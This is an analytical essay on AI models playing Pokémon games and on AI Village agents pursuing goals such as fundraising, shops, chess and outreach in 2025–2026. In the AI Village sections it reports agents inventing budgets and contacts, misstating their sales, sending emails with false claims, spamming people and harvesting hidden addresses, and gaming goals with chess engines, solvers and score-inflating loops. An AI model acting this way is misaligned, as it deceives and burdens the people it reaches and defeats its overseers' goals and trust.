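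Bradshaw thought this difference made it impossible to say which model was better, because Gemini's text map and detailed labels were a large advantage. Bradshaw argued that with enough help of that kind, the game would hardly test the model. Zhang seemed to agree, replying "Better framework, in my opinion" when a Reddit user asked why Gemini had been so much more successful than Claude. The stream's information page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, included a request that viewers not treat the run as a benchmark.

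Critics also objected that Zhang had kept improving the harness as Gemini ran into trouble. Some instructions became specific, such as a reminder to use Surf if a long route crossed water. One reader wondered whether the final version could beat the game from the beginning, since a late change might have broken something an earlier section needed. The May run resolved this doubt, because Gemini finished the game with a harness that Zhang had finalized before it began.

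A commenter on Bradshaw's article defended Gemini, calling the article's premise a straw man because nobody had claimed that the stream was a rigorous test. The commenter said that getting so far with fairly light scaffolding was still a win for the model, and argued that it was unreasonable to insist on a harness like Claude's, because that harness was not public and had plainly not worked. Other defenders pointed out that companies using AI also watch where it fails and build something to help, as Zhang did.

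These are good arguments about what a capable programmer can achieve with Gemini, but they do little to answer Bradshaw's question of how good the model is by itself. Finishing the game is also not remarkable in itself. In 2017 a conventional program called PokeBotBad completed *Pokémon Red* in 1 hour 48 minutes, faster than the human record at the time, and in early 2025 a small neural network that researchers had trained specifically on the game also finished it. The streams are interesting because nobody built the models to play Pokémon, so a win becomes less interesting as developers add more game-specific help.

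The best way to separate the model's contribution from the harness's would be to change one at a time. Zhang's project provides some evidence from changing only the model. *Gemini 2.5* compares 2.5 Pro with 2.5 Flash on the same harness and finds that the choice of model strongly affects progress. Flash could not plan the long routes that Pro managed, and often missed simpler ones. The *Crystal* race is further evidence that even a generous harness does not make the models perform equally well.

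Nobody has published a pair of complete Pokémon runs in which only the harness differed, but OpenAI made a similar comparison on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. With the benchmark's official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI then let the model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next, and had the software summarise the record when it grew too long instead of deleting the oldest part. The score rose to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI was promoting its own software and had good reason to look for settings that suited its model, but neither change gave the model any information about the games. If memory settings alone can make this much difference, Pokémon harnesses with similar descriptions may not be equivalent.

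A proper comparison of the models in Pokémon would have been expensive. In spring 2025 *Research Notes* estimated that getting a model through Mt. Moon took about 50,000 steps and cost about $1,500. The developers of the three main streams each had free access to only one company's models. Luck also affected the results. Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied wildly between attempts, and Gemini once failed in the Safari Zone because the trainer's bag was too full to hold the item it needed. Bradshaw thought a rigorous test would need at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, and there would be new models to test by then.

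Gemini's supporters gained a better argument in early 2026, when a Gemini model beat *Pokémon Blue* with about as much help as Claude had. This shows that later Gemini models could manage without most of Zhang's original harness, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have done so in 2025.

The dates give a rough estimate of how much the harness mattered. Gemini first won with a strong harness in May 2025 and with a light one about ten months later. Claude won with a light harness around two months after that. This suggests that Google's lead was closer to two months than to a year, and that the stronger harness explains most of the rest of the gap. The estimate could easily be wrong by several months because it depends on when developers tried each combination of model and harness. A Gemini model might have won with a light harness earlier if Zhang had set one up. Claude's harness also changed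 over this period, and nobody ran the older models on the new version.

### What the models already knew

*Red* and *Blue* are among the most thoroughly documented games in existence, and the models have evidently absorbed a good deal from published walkthroughs.

People disagree about how much of Gemini's win to credit to its reasoning and how much to Zhang's programming, but some of the credit may belong to Gemini's memory of the game. To leave Cerulean City, the player has to notice a small tree on the east side and cut it down. Gemini recalled this in its first run, and early Claude models did not. Long-time viewers think this explains much of Gemini's early lead. Later Claude models could also recall the tree, along with the order of the main events and roughly where to find important items.

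The model's knowledge of the games could also mislead it. In *Red* and *Blue*, a thirsty guard lets the player through in exchange for a drink from a vending machine, but in the remakes the guard wants tea, an item that does not exist in the originals. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model mixed up the versions and spent many hours looking for tea. For the May run, Zhang told the model to play like someone new to the game and to disregard what it knew about events and item locations. The model then avoided several mistakes of this kind, but the instruction may also have kept it from using correct knowledge at a few important points.

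Such instructions do not work completely. Hu also told Fable 5 in capital letters not to rely on memorised knowledge, but at turn 78 of *FireRed* it correctly predicted that the rival would choose Charmander. Much later it recognised a minor trainer by a line about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon that trainer used. Its notes and reasoning were full of the game's English place names, although Hu was using a Chinese translation. Hu points out that the model never trusted its memory over the screen. It checked what it remembered, which is sensible play but means that the run did not test how well it could explore an unknown world.

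To see how much this mattered, Hu tried the same model and harness on *Crystal*. Fable 5 could recall the general route, but not in the same detail. In 763 turns, with several restarts, it never got past Route 29, the first road in the game. In *FireRed* it had crossed the first road in both directions and completed an errand within 278 turns. Hu concludes that the model's fluency depends on how much detail it recalls, not on how well it sees.

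Hu (2026), in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, reports a third run that fits this explanation. Fable 5 had memorised *Pokémon Sapphire* as thoroughly as *FireRed*, and progressed even faster in it. However, both are Game Boy Advance games, with larger and more detailed pictures than *Crystal*, a game for an older console, and better pictures would produce the same pattern as better memory. Route 29 may also be harder to read than the first road in *FireRed*, and Hu ran each game only once. The turn-78 note is firm evidence that Fable 5 had memorised parts of the story, but the comparison with *Crystal* only weakly supports the idea that memory determined whether it succeeded.

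A remembered walkthrough can only help so much, because the models seem to know the outline of the game much better than the solutions to particular mazes and switch puzzles. Opus 4.5 knew the general course of the story but still used about 162,000 steps in two buildings, where it had to work out which doors were open and recognise a key when it saw one.

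## What the AI Village agents achieved, with and without human help

In the Pokémon streams, the developer supplied most of the help in advance, through the harness. In the AI Village, the organisers and viewers in the chat also helped while the agents were working, which makes it hard to say how much an agent did by itself.

Between April and December 2025, the organisers gave 16 goals to a changing group of 19 models. In its review of the year, AI Digest credits active human participation for the early results and calls the later ones, after the chat closed to viewers, "almost fully autonomous". This description is broadly fair, although people continued to help in other ways. The table lists the main goals.

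| Goal in 2025 | Target | Result | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, April–May | As much money as possible | $1,984 | Viewers advised, distracted and donated |
| Story event, May–June | 100 people | 23 people | Staff ended the venue search, a volunteer hosted |
| Merchandise, June–July | The most profit | $255 between four shops | Viewers helped at first, staff rescued one agent |
| Experiment, September | 126 participants | 39, with no control condition | Staff stopped misleading statements to participants |
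| Poverty, October | As large a reduction as possible | A benefits website, no known effect | Little |
| Newsletter, late 2025 | A following on Substack | 98 subscribers in a week for the best | Viewers among the likely readers |
| Chess, December | Win the tournament | Checkmates only with a chess engine | Staff got agents through the site's sign-up |
| Kindness, December | Many acts, each confirmed as welcome | Over 100 emails, few thanks | Recipients complained, staff stopped it |

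### The first fundraiser

The agents picked Helen Keller International, which works against malnutrition and blindness, and raised $1,481 for it. They later added the Malaria Consortium and raised $503 for that. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly the best agent. It set up the donation page, ran a Twitter account, answered questions from the public and sent out a press release. The others contributed much less. Reddit suspended o1 for being a bot, and GPT-4o kept pausing itself for reasons the organisers never worked out.

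Viewers got agents unstuck. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an email thanking donors, it made up the address, and a person had to explain that debugging would not get the email delivered. Viewers also made suggestions, such as using ChatGPT to draw the team's profile picture. Others treated the agents as free labour or a toy. They asked for an arcade game, maths lessons in Spanish and a four-day itinerary for Warsaw, and one prompted an attempt to create a page on OnlyFans, a site best known for pornography. The organisers introduced chat moderation earlier than planned. They also had to urge the agents to stop writing progress trackers and work on fundraising.

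Most importantly, viewers gave money. A year later, Tekofsky (2026) wrote in *More capable AI, less money raised* that people watching the agents were the main source of donations. The total therefore reflects the audience's size and goodwill as much as the agents' skill at persuading strangers. Four agents worked for 60 hours, so it comes to about $8 per agent-hour.

### Twenty-three people in a park

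The agents then set themselves the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. They spent weeks looking for a venue. Libraries and recreation centres required permits or long notice, and one commercial space quoted $7,500 to $15,500, which the agents did not have. The agent leading the search, o3, also made up a budget, a phone and a list of 93 contacts. After about 20 days, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organisers told the agents to drop the search and pick a park. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

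On 18 June 2025, 23 people attended an event that the AI Village agents had organized to celebrate a story. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* credits the agents with the story, the slides, the sign-up form, the website and a feedback survey. The agents also recruited the host, Larissa Schiavo. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a summary written by a Claude model, puts attendance at about 25 and adds that Claude Opus 4 rewrote a slide during the event after someone noticed its text was missing.

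The agents could write and publicise, and at least one of them could improvise. But two days before the event they believed nobody had signed up, because they had not checked the right form, which listed eight names. Viewers had to teach them to paste web links instead of retyping them from memory and getting them wrong. A person made the decision to stop looking for a room, which made the event possible. The agents did not organise the event entirely by themselves, though they did far more of the work than they would have in a typical publicity stunt.

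### When the chat closed

The merchandise contest began on 26 June 2025, with each agent running its own online shop. For the first few days, viewers were as active as before. They solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, for the two Claude agents. Claude Opus 4 tried for over 75 minutes to create a shop before a viewer noticed that its chosen name was too long. Other viewers filled the chat with invented market news. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* gives the examples of a 225 per cent rise in squirrel merchandise and a presidential subsidy for Japanese bears, and Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced its own design with a drawing of a bear.

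The organisers then restricted the chat to agents. In their notes to Gemini 2.5 Pro's account of the contest, *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, they explain that they wanted to see which strategies the agents would adopt without advice and how well they would carry them out.

Sources differ on when the chat closed to viewers. AI Digest's review places the change midway through the merchandise contest and describes July to September as a period with no humans in the chat, whereas Binksmith says viewers could write in it from April to August 2025. Both can be right, because the chat closed more than once. A viewer was still giving advice on 30 June, so the first closure probably came around the start of July. On 16 July, Binksmith ended the contest with a message telling the agents that the chat was open again for their holiday (reproduced in AI Digest's *Holiday*,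 2025). The lasting closure must have come between then and the end of August. Goals from September onwards are therefore the safest examples of work without viewers in the chat, while the merchandise contest took place partly with them and partly without.

Binksmith says the early agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they "needed hand-holding to get anywhere". Once better models could act alone, closing the chat made the organisers more confident that the agents had come up with a strategy themselves. Binksmith says only that they "probably" did, because agents still read websites and receive email.

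The contest produced $979 in revenue and $255 in profit from 44 orders. AI Digest's review gives sales as $200, which is presumably the profit, rounded. Claude Opus 4 won with $126 in profit, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with $68, o3 with $39 and Gemini with $22. The organisers took these numbers from the shops' accounts. The agents had been badly wrong about their own sales, and o3 thought it had sold nothing when it had eight orders.

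Gemini also had human help in making its $22. On 10 July two people from the project found that it had been clicking in the wrong places and restarted its computer. It had its T-shirt in the shop with five days left.

When the chat reopened, viewers immediately reported that most of the T-shirts came in only one size. One customer had bought an extra-small shirt that did not fit because no other size was available. None of the four agents had noticed the problem. The agents could keep a shop running without viewers, but the episode suggests, though it is only an anecdote, that they were poor at seeing the shop as a customer would.

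### Working without viewers

The agents still had contact with people after the chat closed. In mid-August the organisers gave them a "human use" tool for requesting a helper. AI Digest's *Holiday*, another summary by a Claude model, describes Gemini testing the tool by asking for a photograph of someone's surroundings and getting one of a garden. Later that month viewers could also play board games against the agents, as Binksmith announced in the opening message of AI Digest's *Complete as many games as you can in a week!* (2025). During that goal Gemini asked for help after 19 failed attempts to find a working game.

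Staff also helped the agents. In August, the agents spent two days trying to share a questionnaire, until a staff member found the correct link and pasted it into the chat. This kind of help had become fairly rare by 2026. In a 20-hour week, the organisers typically sent one message announcing the goal and one to four more to steer the agents.

In their September experiment, the agents set out to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. This required showing different versions of the AI to different participants and comparing their answers. The agents recruited 39 of a planned 126 participants, even though CAPTCHAs had shut them out of many websites. But according to AI Digest, they had never put the different versions into the study, so there would have been nothing to compare however many people took part. The organisers also had to intervene because the agents were unintentionally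 misleading people about payment and about approval from an ethics board.

Claude Opus 4.5 did best at the newsletter goal, gaining 98 subscribers in one week. It had only eight more when AI Digest wrote its review. Village viewers were often the agents' audience and customers, so some of the 98 were probably already following the project. This was still one of the better results of the year, because the agent wrote, published and answered readers without help, and people chose to sign up.

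It is harder to say how much credit the agents deserve for the chess tournament in December. Lichess, the website they used, bans computer assistance, and Binksmith had to explain that they could play there as long as they played only each other. Binksmith also solved their CAPTCHAs and gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a working login. AI Digest's *Compete against each other in an online chess tournament* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 tried clicking for 28 consecutive sessions without making a move. It then switched to typed commands, which worked at once, and it had made 91 moves by the end.

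DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 each finished with three wins and one loss. AI Digest later found that the only checkmates came from agents that had used Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human player, instead of choosing their own moves. Connecting a chess engine to a website is a real programming achievement, but the organisers were trying to observe something else.

AI Digest's review says that Opus 4.5 played 15 chess matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight, and cites this as evidence that newer models work at nearly twice the pace. The organisers' list of results shows that Opus 4.5 lost all three games it finished and Sonnet finished none. Most of the matches must have been incomplete, so the match counts are a better measure of activity than of success.

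### Why the agents need permission to write to people

With the chat closed, the agents mostly used email to reach people. For the poverty goal in October 2025, they built a website to help people find out which benefits they could claim, then wrote to charities about it. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports that they contacted more than 50 charities and received no replies, although Kozobarich mentions a polite and probably automatic rejection from one. While working on this goal and the next, a puzzle game, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, but only dozens arrived because the other addresses did not exist. Most of the 300 contained false claims about who was already using the agents' work.

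The agents' goal for Christmas week was to do random acts of kindness. The organisers asked for confirmation that each recipient appreciated the act, but the agents mostly counted emails sent. They wrote to thank well-known programmers and scientists, and Claude Opus 4.5 found a way to get email addresses from GitHub even when the owners had hidden them. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that the agents had counted 157 acts by Christmas Day, but it mentions only one warm reply, from the owner of a chair-caning business.

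Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop". Dan Abramov, another programmer, asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed why spam is not kindness. The developer Simon Willison publicised another case, an email to Rob Pike, who co-created the language Go.

On 26 December Binksmith banned the agents from emailing anyone who had not contacted them first. The agents then began offering unrequested help on GitHub, and within the hour Binksmith banned that too.

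A complete ban would have made many later goals impossible. In April 2026 the organisers introduced a tool that agents use to submit a message and its recipient for approval. The organisers approve only messages that should provide "substantial value to the human recipient", because they had found that agents overestimated this value or did not consider it. Agents may still answer people who write to them, and they may contact AI systems outside the Village without approval.

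The rule seems sensible, because the agents could send emails with almost no effort while each recipient had to spend time reading one, and the agents did not count that time in their own records of success. But results from before and after the rule are not comparable for any goal that depends on reaching people.

### The second fundraiser

In April 2026, to mark the Village's first anniversary, the organisers had its strongest agents raise money again, this time for Doctors Without Borders. They wanted to run the best available models for about as many hours as in 2025, but with no viewers in the chat. The donation page listed a target of $5,000 (AI Village, 2026). The agents raised $510, about a quarter of the 2025 total, from 17 donors.

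The 2026 agents produced much more than their predecessors. AI Digest lists a 29-page campaign website, two videos, a trivia game, a memory game about medical supplies and a poem that would unlock when donations reached $500. Tekofsky considers these agents far more capable than the earlier ones and gives two main reasons they raised less money: fewer people followed along, partly because they could no longer take part in the chat, and an AI-run fundraiser was no longer a novelty.

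Several other things had changed. The approval tool arrived in the middle of the campaign, and a fault in it lost all the requests from its first day. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) reported in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that requests to post on Reddit and other sites were still waiting for an answer.

The agents were also trying to beat the wrong record. They had found a figure of $232 on an old page and believed it was the previous year's total. By 14 April they had $300 and thought they had won, until Binksmith told them the real total was nearly $2,000.

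The agents mostly promoted the campaign to other AIs, which had no money to give. They had spent the previous week on social networks for AI agents and kept posting there. On ClawPrint, a blogging site with 37 writers, Claude Opus 4.6 posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The approval rule may have encouraged this, since it still allowed them to use those sites. Kozobarich adds that the agents worried that people would not trust an AI asking for money, and put more work into ways of verifying the campaign than into finding donors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds of Twitter followers in 2025, but GPT-5.4 barely reached ten.

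The second campaign also had human help. One supporter, known as Minuteandone, told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible. The same person found broken links, suggested making a game and objected that the automatic thank-you letters were misleading. The agents fixed these problems quickly, and they needed help noticing problems more often than fixing them.

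The two campaigns differed in too many ways for us to tell from the comparison how much the open chat affected donations. A large effect of the chat, of novelty, or of both could explain the drop from $1,984 to $510. The drop is evidence that a more capable model won't necessarily raise more money. Donations depended on people finding the campaign and caring about it, and better websites did little to help with either.

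### What it cost

Both fundraisers cost much more to run than they raised. At the first season's monthly rate, the first fundraiser cost roughly $4,700 over 38 days, or $2.40 for every dollar raised. Only a few of the Village's agents were fundraising in April, but even a quarter of the Village's monthly bill, which had grown to about $10,000 by mid-2026, would be $2,500, nearly five times what they raised. Including staff time would widen both gaps.

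The organisers would have done more for charity by donating the money directly, but they were paying to learn what agents do. Some people think the project is far too small for that purpose. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo pledged $100,000 and guessed that funders of AI safety should provide $4 million a year, about 33 times the project's computing and infrastructure bill in mid-2026.

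### Goals since summer 2026

In June 2026 the strongest agents worked on reducing global suffering, a goal similar to the poverty one. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) reports that in a week they built a first-aid guide with 14 topics that also works offline, and got the search engine Bing to list it. The guide was a more complete product than the benefits website, but the listing does not show that anyone used it, and the earlier project had failed to find users.

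The other agents were playing games that week and had to maximise an "impressiveness" score. They ran millions of loops of arithmetic to raise it until Binksmith intervened. They then completed sixteen classic text adventures, but many used solver programs, much as DeepSeek had used a chess engine. The organisers repeated the goal the following week with everyone taking part. The opening message in AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) criticises the use of solvers.

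In a contest to be the best AI assistant, the agents did something closer to office work. Each day one agent played a client and the others did the client's jobs. One client, the owner of a printing studio, wanted 5,000 copies of a festival programme on a budget of $9,500, and the assistants persuaded the client to accept 1,200 copies and a free digital version instead. According to AI Digest, the agents unanimously voted Claude Opus 4.8 the best assistant. They marked Gemini 3.5 Flash down for inventing facts, including a supplier's price and members of staff. The assistants caught many of one another's mistakes, but because agents were the workers, clients and judges, the contest is weak evidence of whether a real customer would have been satisfied.

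On 6 July the organisers put 22 agents, each with a different goal, into one room. Claude Opus 4.8 was assigned to help all the others achieve their goals, and AI Digest says it built a shared website and passed on messages.

By then the agents could produce almost any amount of material. On 3 July, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,000 short essays, totalling about 300,000 words, between 9:00 am and 4:30 pm. It finished one every 27 seconds on average, much faster than anyone could read them.

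## Seeing the screen and finding the way

Writing was much easier for the agents than finding a door or a button. An agent that works from pictures has to recognise what is on the screen, keep track of where things are once they are out of view, and look in the right place for what it needs next. Failures in any of these look much the same to a viewer, because the trainer wanders about and gets nowhere, but they need different remedies. Better image recognition helps an agent tell a door from a wall, and a map helps it find the door again, but neither helps much if the agent never looks at the side of the room where the door is.

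### Recognising doors, trees and people

*Pokémon Red* opens in the trainer's bedroom, with a staircase at the back right, a bed at the lower left and a plant at the lower right. *Research Notes* reports that in spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and usually o3 walked straight to the bed or the plant, stating confidently that the stairs were there. They then typically wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real ones by chance. On one of several attempts, o3 went directly to the staircase, which the experimenter never saw another model do, but it then got stuck at the front door.

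The models were no better at recognising people. They confused the nurse in a Pokémon Center with other people in the room or with the healing machine, and they mistook balls on the ground for characters. They also saw buildings where there were none and walked up and down looking for the entrance. They made these mistakes even though an overlay coloured open squares cyan, blocked squares red and people maroon. When the experimenter had Claude 3.7 draw a text map while its character stood in tall grass in Viridian Forest, it drew almost nothing but trees.

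Part of the difficulty is that the artwork is so small. A tree, a door or a person has to fit into about one 16-by-16-dot square of the Game Boy's screen. Engadget suggests that people use their imagination to fill in what a few pixels show only roughly. Julian Togelius, a researcher quoted in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*, described a language model's first task as "What do these pixels mean?" Claude also gets only still pictures, so it does not see the trainer walking or hear the trainer bump into a tree. A collision may show up only as a screenshot that looks like the last one.

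The trees that a trainer can cut down were especially hard to recognize because they look a lot like ordinary trees. Claude 3.7 cut one that stood fairly alone near the third gym, but could not pick one out among other trees. *Research Notes* says this is almost certainly why its run stopped making progress. A commenter who knew both streams wrote that Gemini could sometimes identify the right tree from a screenshot, but Claude never could. Gemini did not need to do this on its own stream, because the harness labelled the trees in text.

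Even in 2025, there was a sign that poor vision was only part of the problem. Another commenter, experimenting mostly with the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash, found that mentioning a feature, such as the red mat at an exit, often made the model start to notice and use it. The commenter did not have to say where the mat was. The hint did not change the image, so the model must already have been receiving enough visual information to find the mat but not using it.

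### Keeping track of places

An agent can recognise a door and still not know where that door is a minute later. *Research Notes* calls all three 2025 models hopeless at any route more complicated than a straight line, even when given a numbered grid and a written explanation of how coordinates work. The maps they drew for themselves had inconsistent coordinates, and the directions were often wrong.

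The experimenter tried to make up for this by shading in blue every square the trainer had already visited. The shading helped only slightly until the experimenter told Claude to use it for a "depth-first search", which means following one branch of a maze to its end before going back to try another. Claude then explored Viridian Forest in a fairly orderly way, though it lost confidence just short of the exit. It evidently knew the method already but had not thought to use it until told.

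Buildings that change are harder to navigate. In Cinnabar Mansion, pressing a switch opens some barriers and closes others, so the player has to remember the layout and which barriers are currently open. Opus 4.5 could not connect the switches with the barriers, and it kept recording wrong conclusions in its notes. This was the main reason it spent 112,000 steps there. The Safari Zone is also large and confusing, but its paths don't change, which may be why Opus 4.5 got through it in 8,000 steps by searching one area after another.

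### Looking in the right place

By late 2025, poor vision could no longer explain every long delay. Opus 4.5 usually recognised doors, gyms and Pokémon Centers as soon as they appeared, yet objects in plain view delayed it for weeks.

The fourth gym, Erika's, stands behind a tree that the trainer has to cut down. Opus 4.5 spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling the top of the building, looking for a way in. It correctly identified the cutting technique as relevant but tried to use it on the roof. It also kept trying to walk through walls. Eventually it gave up and went to the Rocket Hideout. When it returned, more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost immediately.

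The model was probably looking for different things on the two visits, since neither it nor its vision had changed. On one pass it walked by the tree while searching for an open path, then noticed it minutes later on the way back, after it had stopped looking for the path. Inside the gym, it took another few hours to notice the trees between it and Erika.

Opus 4.5 spent about 9,000 of the 13,000 steps between the two visits at a single spot in the Rocket Hideout. The only way forward was over two floor arrows pointing left, but Opus 4.5 was trying to reach a lift it had located to the right. It stood beside the arrows dozens of times, and one long-time viewer estimated that it showed any awareness of them on fewer than five of those occasions. It also tried to step on green boxes as if they were arrows, though elsewhere it could usually tell the two apart. Sometimes it mistook a grey wall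 for the lift, apparently because it was trying to find the lift there.

The viewer compared this to inattentional blindness, the human tendency to miss something obvious while concentrating on something else. In the best-known demonstration, people watching a basketball game fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. The comparison describes the behaviour well, but nobody examined what was going on inside the model, so the cause may be different.

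The harness may also have made the arrows harder to notice. According to the change log that Levine posted, Hershey had marked the spinner squares as "not navigable" for this run, so the only way forward was marked the same way as a wall. A player who trusted the markings would have had good reason to ignore that route. The markings explain less of the difficulty at the gym, where Opus 4.5 eventually found the tree without any change to the harness.

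The delay in Silph Co. had more than one cause. The player needs a key card that lies on the floor in a remote part of this office tower, and the game draws it as a ball, like most other items. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* reports that Opus 4.5, unlike the other Claude models, treated items on the ground as worthless. It kept checking the same floors for weeks, usually without noticing the key card. When it noticed the card, it often dismissed the card as an irrelevant character, even though the harness added a small text label to distinguish items from people. It finally picked up the card on one trip, for no reason that viewers could see.

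Better vision would have helped here, but so would picking up every item it found, as children playing these games tend to do. A player who does that gets the key without having to recognise it. Opus 4.5 was walking past items it could have collected with a few button presses.

### The argument over the Victory Road switches

Viewers disagreed most about the floor switches in Victory Road. Each switch is a round mark on a square of the cave floor, and a boulder has to cover it. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* says that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not see the switches. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach. The later puzzles had too many possible squares for this to work, and the model began to doubt that there was a switch.

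In the comments, a viewer who had watched the run closely disagreed, saying that Opus 4.6, and as far as they remembered Opus 4.5 too, did see that the square looked different. Opus 4.6 often guessed that the mark was an item and so paid it little attention, and at other times called it floor decoration. Occasionally it suggested that the mark might be a switch and pushed the boulder there on purpose, but more often a ladder or another feature distracted it, and it went back to trying squares at random or searching for invisible doors.

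The viewer blamed poor reasoning and a lack of visual memory. A child who reaches Victory Road for the first time doesn't know what a switch looks like either, but has seen dozens of items by then and can tell that this is not one. Opus 4.6 had no such memory of what items looked like. The viewer argued that even so, once it had ruled out an item, it should have reasoned that the one square that looked different was the best place to try the boulder.

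I find the viewer's account more convincing, mainly because Opus 4.6 once wrote down what a switch looked like and did better on the following puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. A description should not have helped if the model could not see the mark. The same thing happened with the red mat, when a few words made the model notice something that had been in the picture all along. However, the viewer was describing months of play from memory, and the note was a single incident rather than an experiment.

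The two accounts may also overlap. A model can detect that a square is unusual without seeing it clearly enough to identify it. Its expectations would then matter a great deal, because a faint circle could pass for an item, a decoration or a switch. Both sharper vision and better reasoning about what the room must contain would make the right answer more likely.

Opus 4.7 finished the game, but this did not settle whether Opus 4.6 had been held back by its vision or its planning. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and the puzzles turned out to be solvable with Claude's level of planning. But Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7* announces better performance on difficult software work as well as "substantially better vision", and the harness had changed too, so we can't tell from the win which ability Opus 4.6 had lacked. A better test would be to give Opus 4.6 a single screenshot of the cave and ask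 it to list every square that looked unusual, then ask separately which of them was most likely to be a switch.

Some of what Opus 4.7 did in Victory Road supports the viewer's emphasis on reasoning. In one puzzle, both its notes and its stored screenshots showed the switch to the left, but it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's review of the two models' recorded play in its puzzle games, found similar evidence outside Pokémon. The most common failure was that a model correctly noticed what an action did to an object, such as rotating it, but formed a false idea of how the game worked.

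### Clicking in the wrong place

Agents in the AI Village had similar trouble with ordinary websites. If an agent's click coordinates are slightly off, the click lands on empty space or on something else. The next screenshot then shows no change or a puzzling one, and it can be hard to tell whether the agent missed or the website is broken.

Gemini 2.5 Pro usually concluded that the website was broken. AI Digest says that during the merchandise contest in summer 2025, it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept misclicking. Gemini's own account describes a "Publish" button that did not respond, a password manager that blocked the sign-up form, and a drawing program that opened whenever it tried to continue. According to the editors' notes, however, the password manager had not blocked the form, and most of the supposed bugs were Gemini's own misclicks and incorrectly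 filled fields, though its terminal, the window for typed commands, did have a real fault at one point.

The harness already had a tool for looking up the exact position of a button, but Gemini was not using it correctly. By the time a staff member worked this out, Gemini had published a plea for help. Gemini took about eight days to list its first product after its shop opened. AI Digest's summary of the contest, which a Claude model wrote, incorrectly states that Gemini never listed a product, but the shop sold four.

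An agent that works only in text cannot misclick. DeepSeek-V3.2 uploads a file by typing a command that contains the file's name, so it does not have to estimate a position on the screen. If it gets the name wrong, it normally sees an error message rather than a screen that looks almost right. Typing also helped Opus 4.5 in the chess tournament, where its moves went through as soon as it stopped clicking and typed them instead.

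Agents still make mistakes when working with text. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, AI Digest's profile of the agent, describes it twice panicking that all its code repositories had vanished, when it had misread the list a command printed. An agent can check for this kind of mistake by running the command again and reading the output more carefully, but after a misclick it first has to suspect that it clicked in the wrong place.

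Low resolution may explain some of the trouble with websites. A commenter on *Research Notes* pointed out that if you shrink a screenshot of a web page to about 500 pixels across, as some image models do, even a person can barely read the labels. This explains less about the trouble with *Pokémon Red*, whose whole screen is only 160 by 144 pixels, so there is little detail to lose. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 can take in images at higher resolution, which should help it more on a desktop than in Victory Road, where a better understanding of what it saw probably mattered more.

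### From Opus 4.5 to Fable 5

Claude's perception improved gradually. *On getting unstuck*, a May 2026 essay prompted by Opus 4.7's win, finds no clear moment when Claude went from playing poorly to playing well. Claude got steadily better at several things at once, including memory and spatial reasoning, until it was barely good enough to finish the game.

Opus 4.5 made the most obvious advance in recognising things. At the start of the game, the player chooses a first Pokémon from three balls on a table. Earlier models had trouble finding the balls or telling them apart, and sometimes took the wrong Pokémon, but Opus 4.5 had no difficulty. It could also reliably identify Professor Oak and pick out Erika from the other people in the gym. It still had not worked out that rival trainers start a battle when the player walks in front of them, and treated these battles as more or less random.

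Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road much faster than Opus 4.5 but had the same problem with the switches. Accounts differ on whether the cause was weak vision or a lack of interest.

Opus 4.7 understood how trainers start battles and could dodge those it saw on the screen. This is harder than it sounds, because the player has to notice the trainer, work out which squares the trainer can see and plan a way round them. Opus 4.7 also saw cuttable trees, though it did not always realise that it could cut them, and it was less likely than Opus 4.5 to imagine that its goal was in front of it. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* compares Opus 4.7's vision to Gemini's a year earlier. This is not high praise, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had played about as well without pictures.

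Opus 4.7 also made mistakes that few children would. In Silph Co., it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt. It already had the key card but could not work out where to use it, so it left and solved the problem on a later visit. It still walked into solid objects to see whether it could pass through them.

Claude Fable 5 made the largest jump. In the vision-only *FireRed* run that Anthropic announced, it played without the coloured squares that earlier models had needed, though they had often ignored them. Fable 5 must therefore have recognised nearly everything that mattered in that game, although it also remembered much about where to go.

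In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu tested how Fable 5 would manage without that memory by giving it a fan-made game, released in January 2026, for which it was unlikely to have read a guide. In 2,000 turns, which took 8 hours 43 minutes, it got as far as a person would in 40 to 60 minutes. With the same harness and number of turns in *FireRed*, it got as far as a person would in two and a half to three hours.

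In one episode, Fable 5 recognised a place but later did not remember where it was. At turn 456, it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, identified it in its reasoning, and walked on. At turn 1,570, it received an errand involving a chef at that Pokémon Center, which it recorded correctly, but it then went back to its starting base. Near the end of the run, it was still guessing which staircase might lead to the town.

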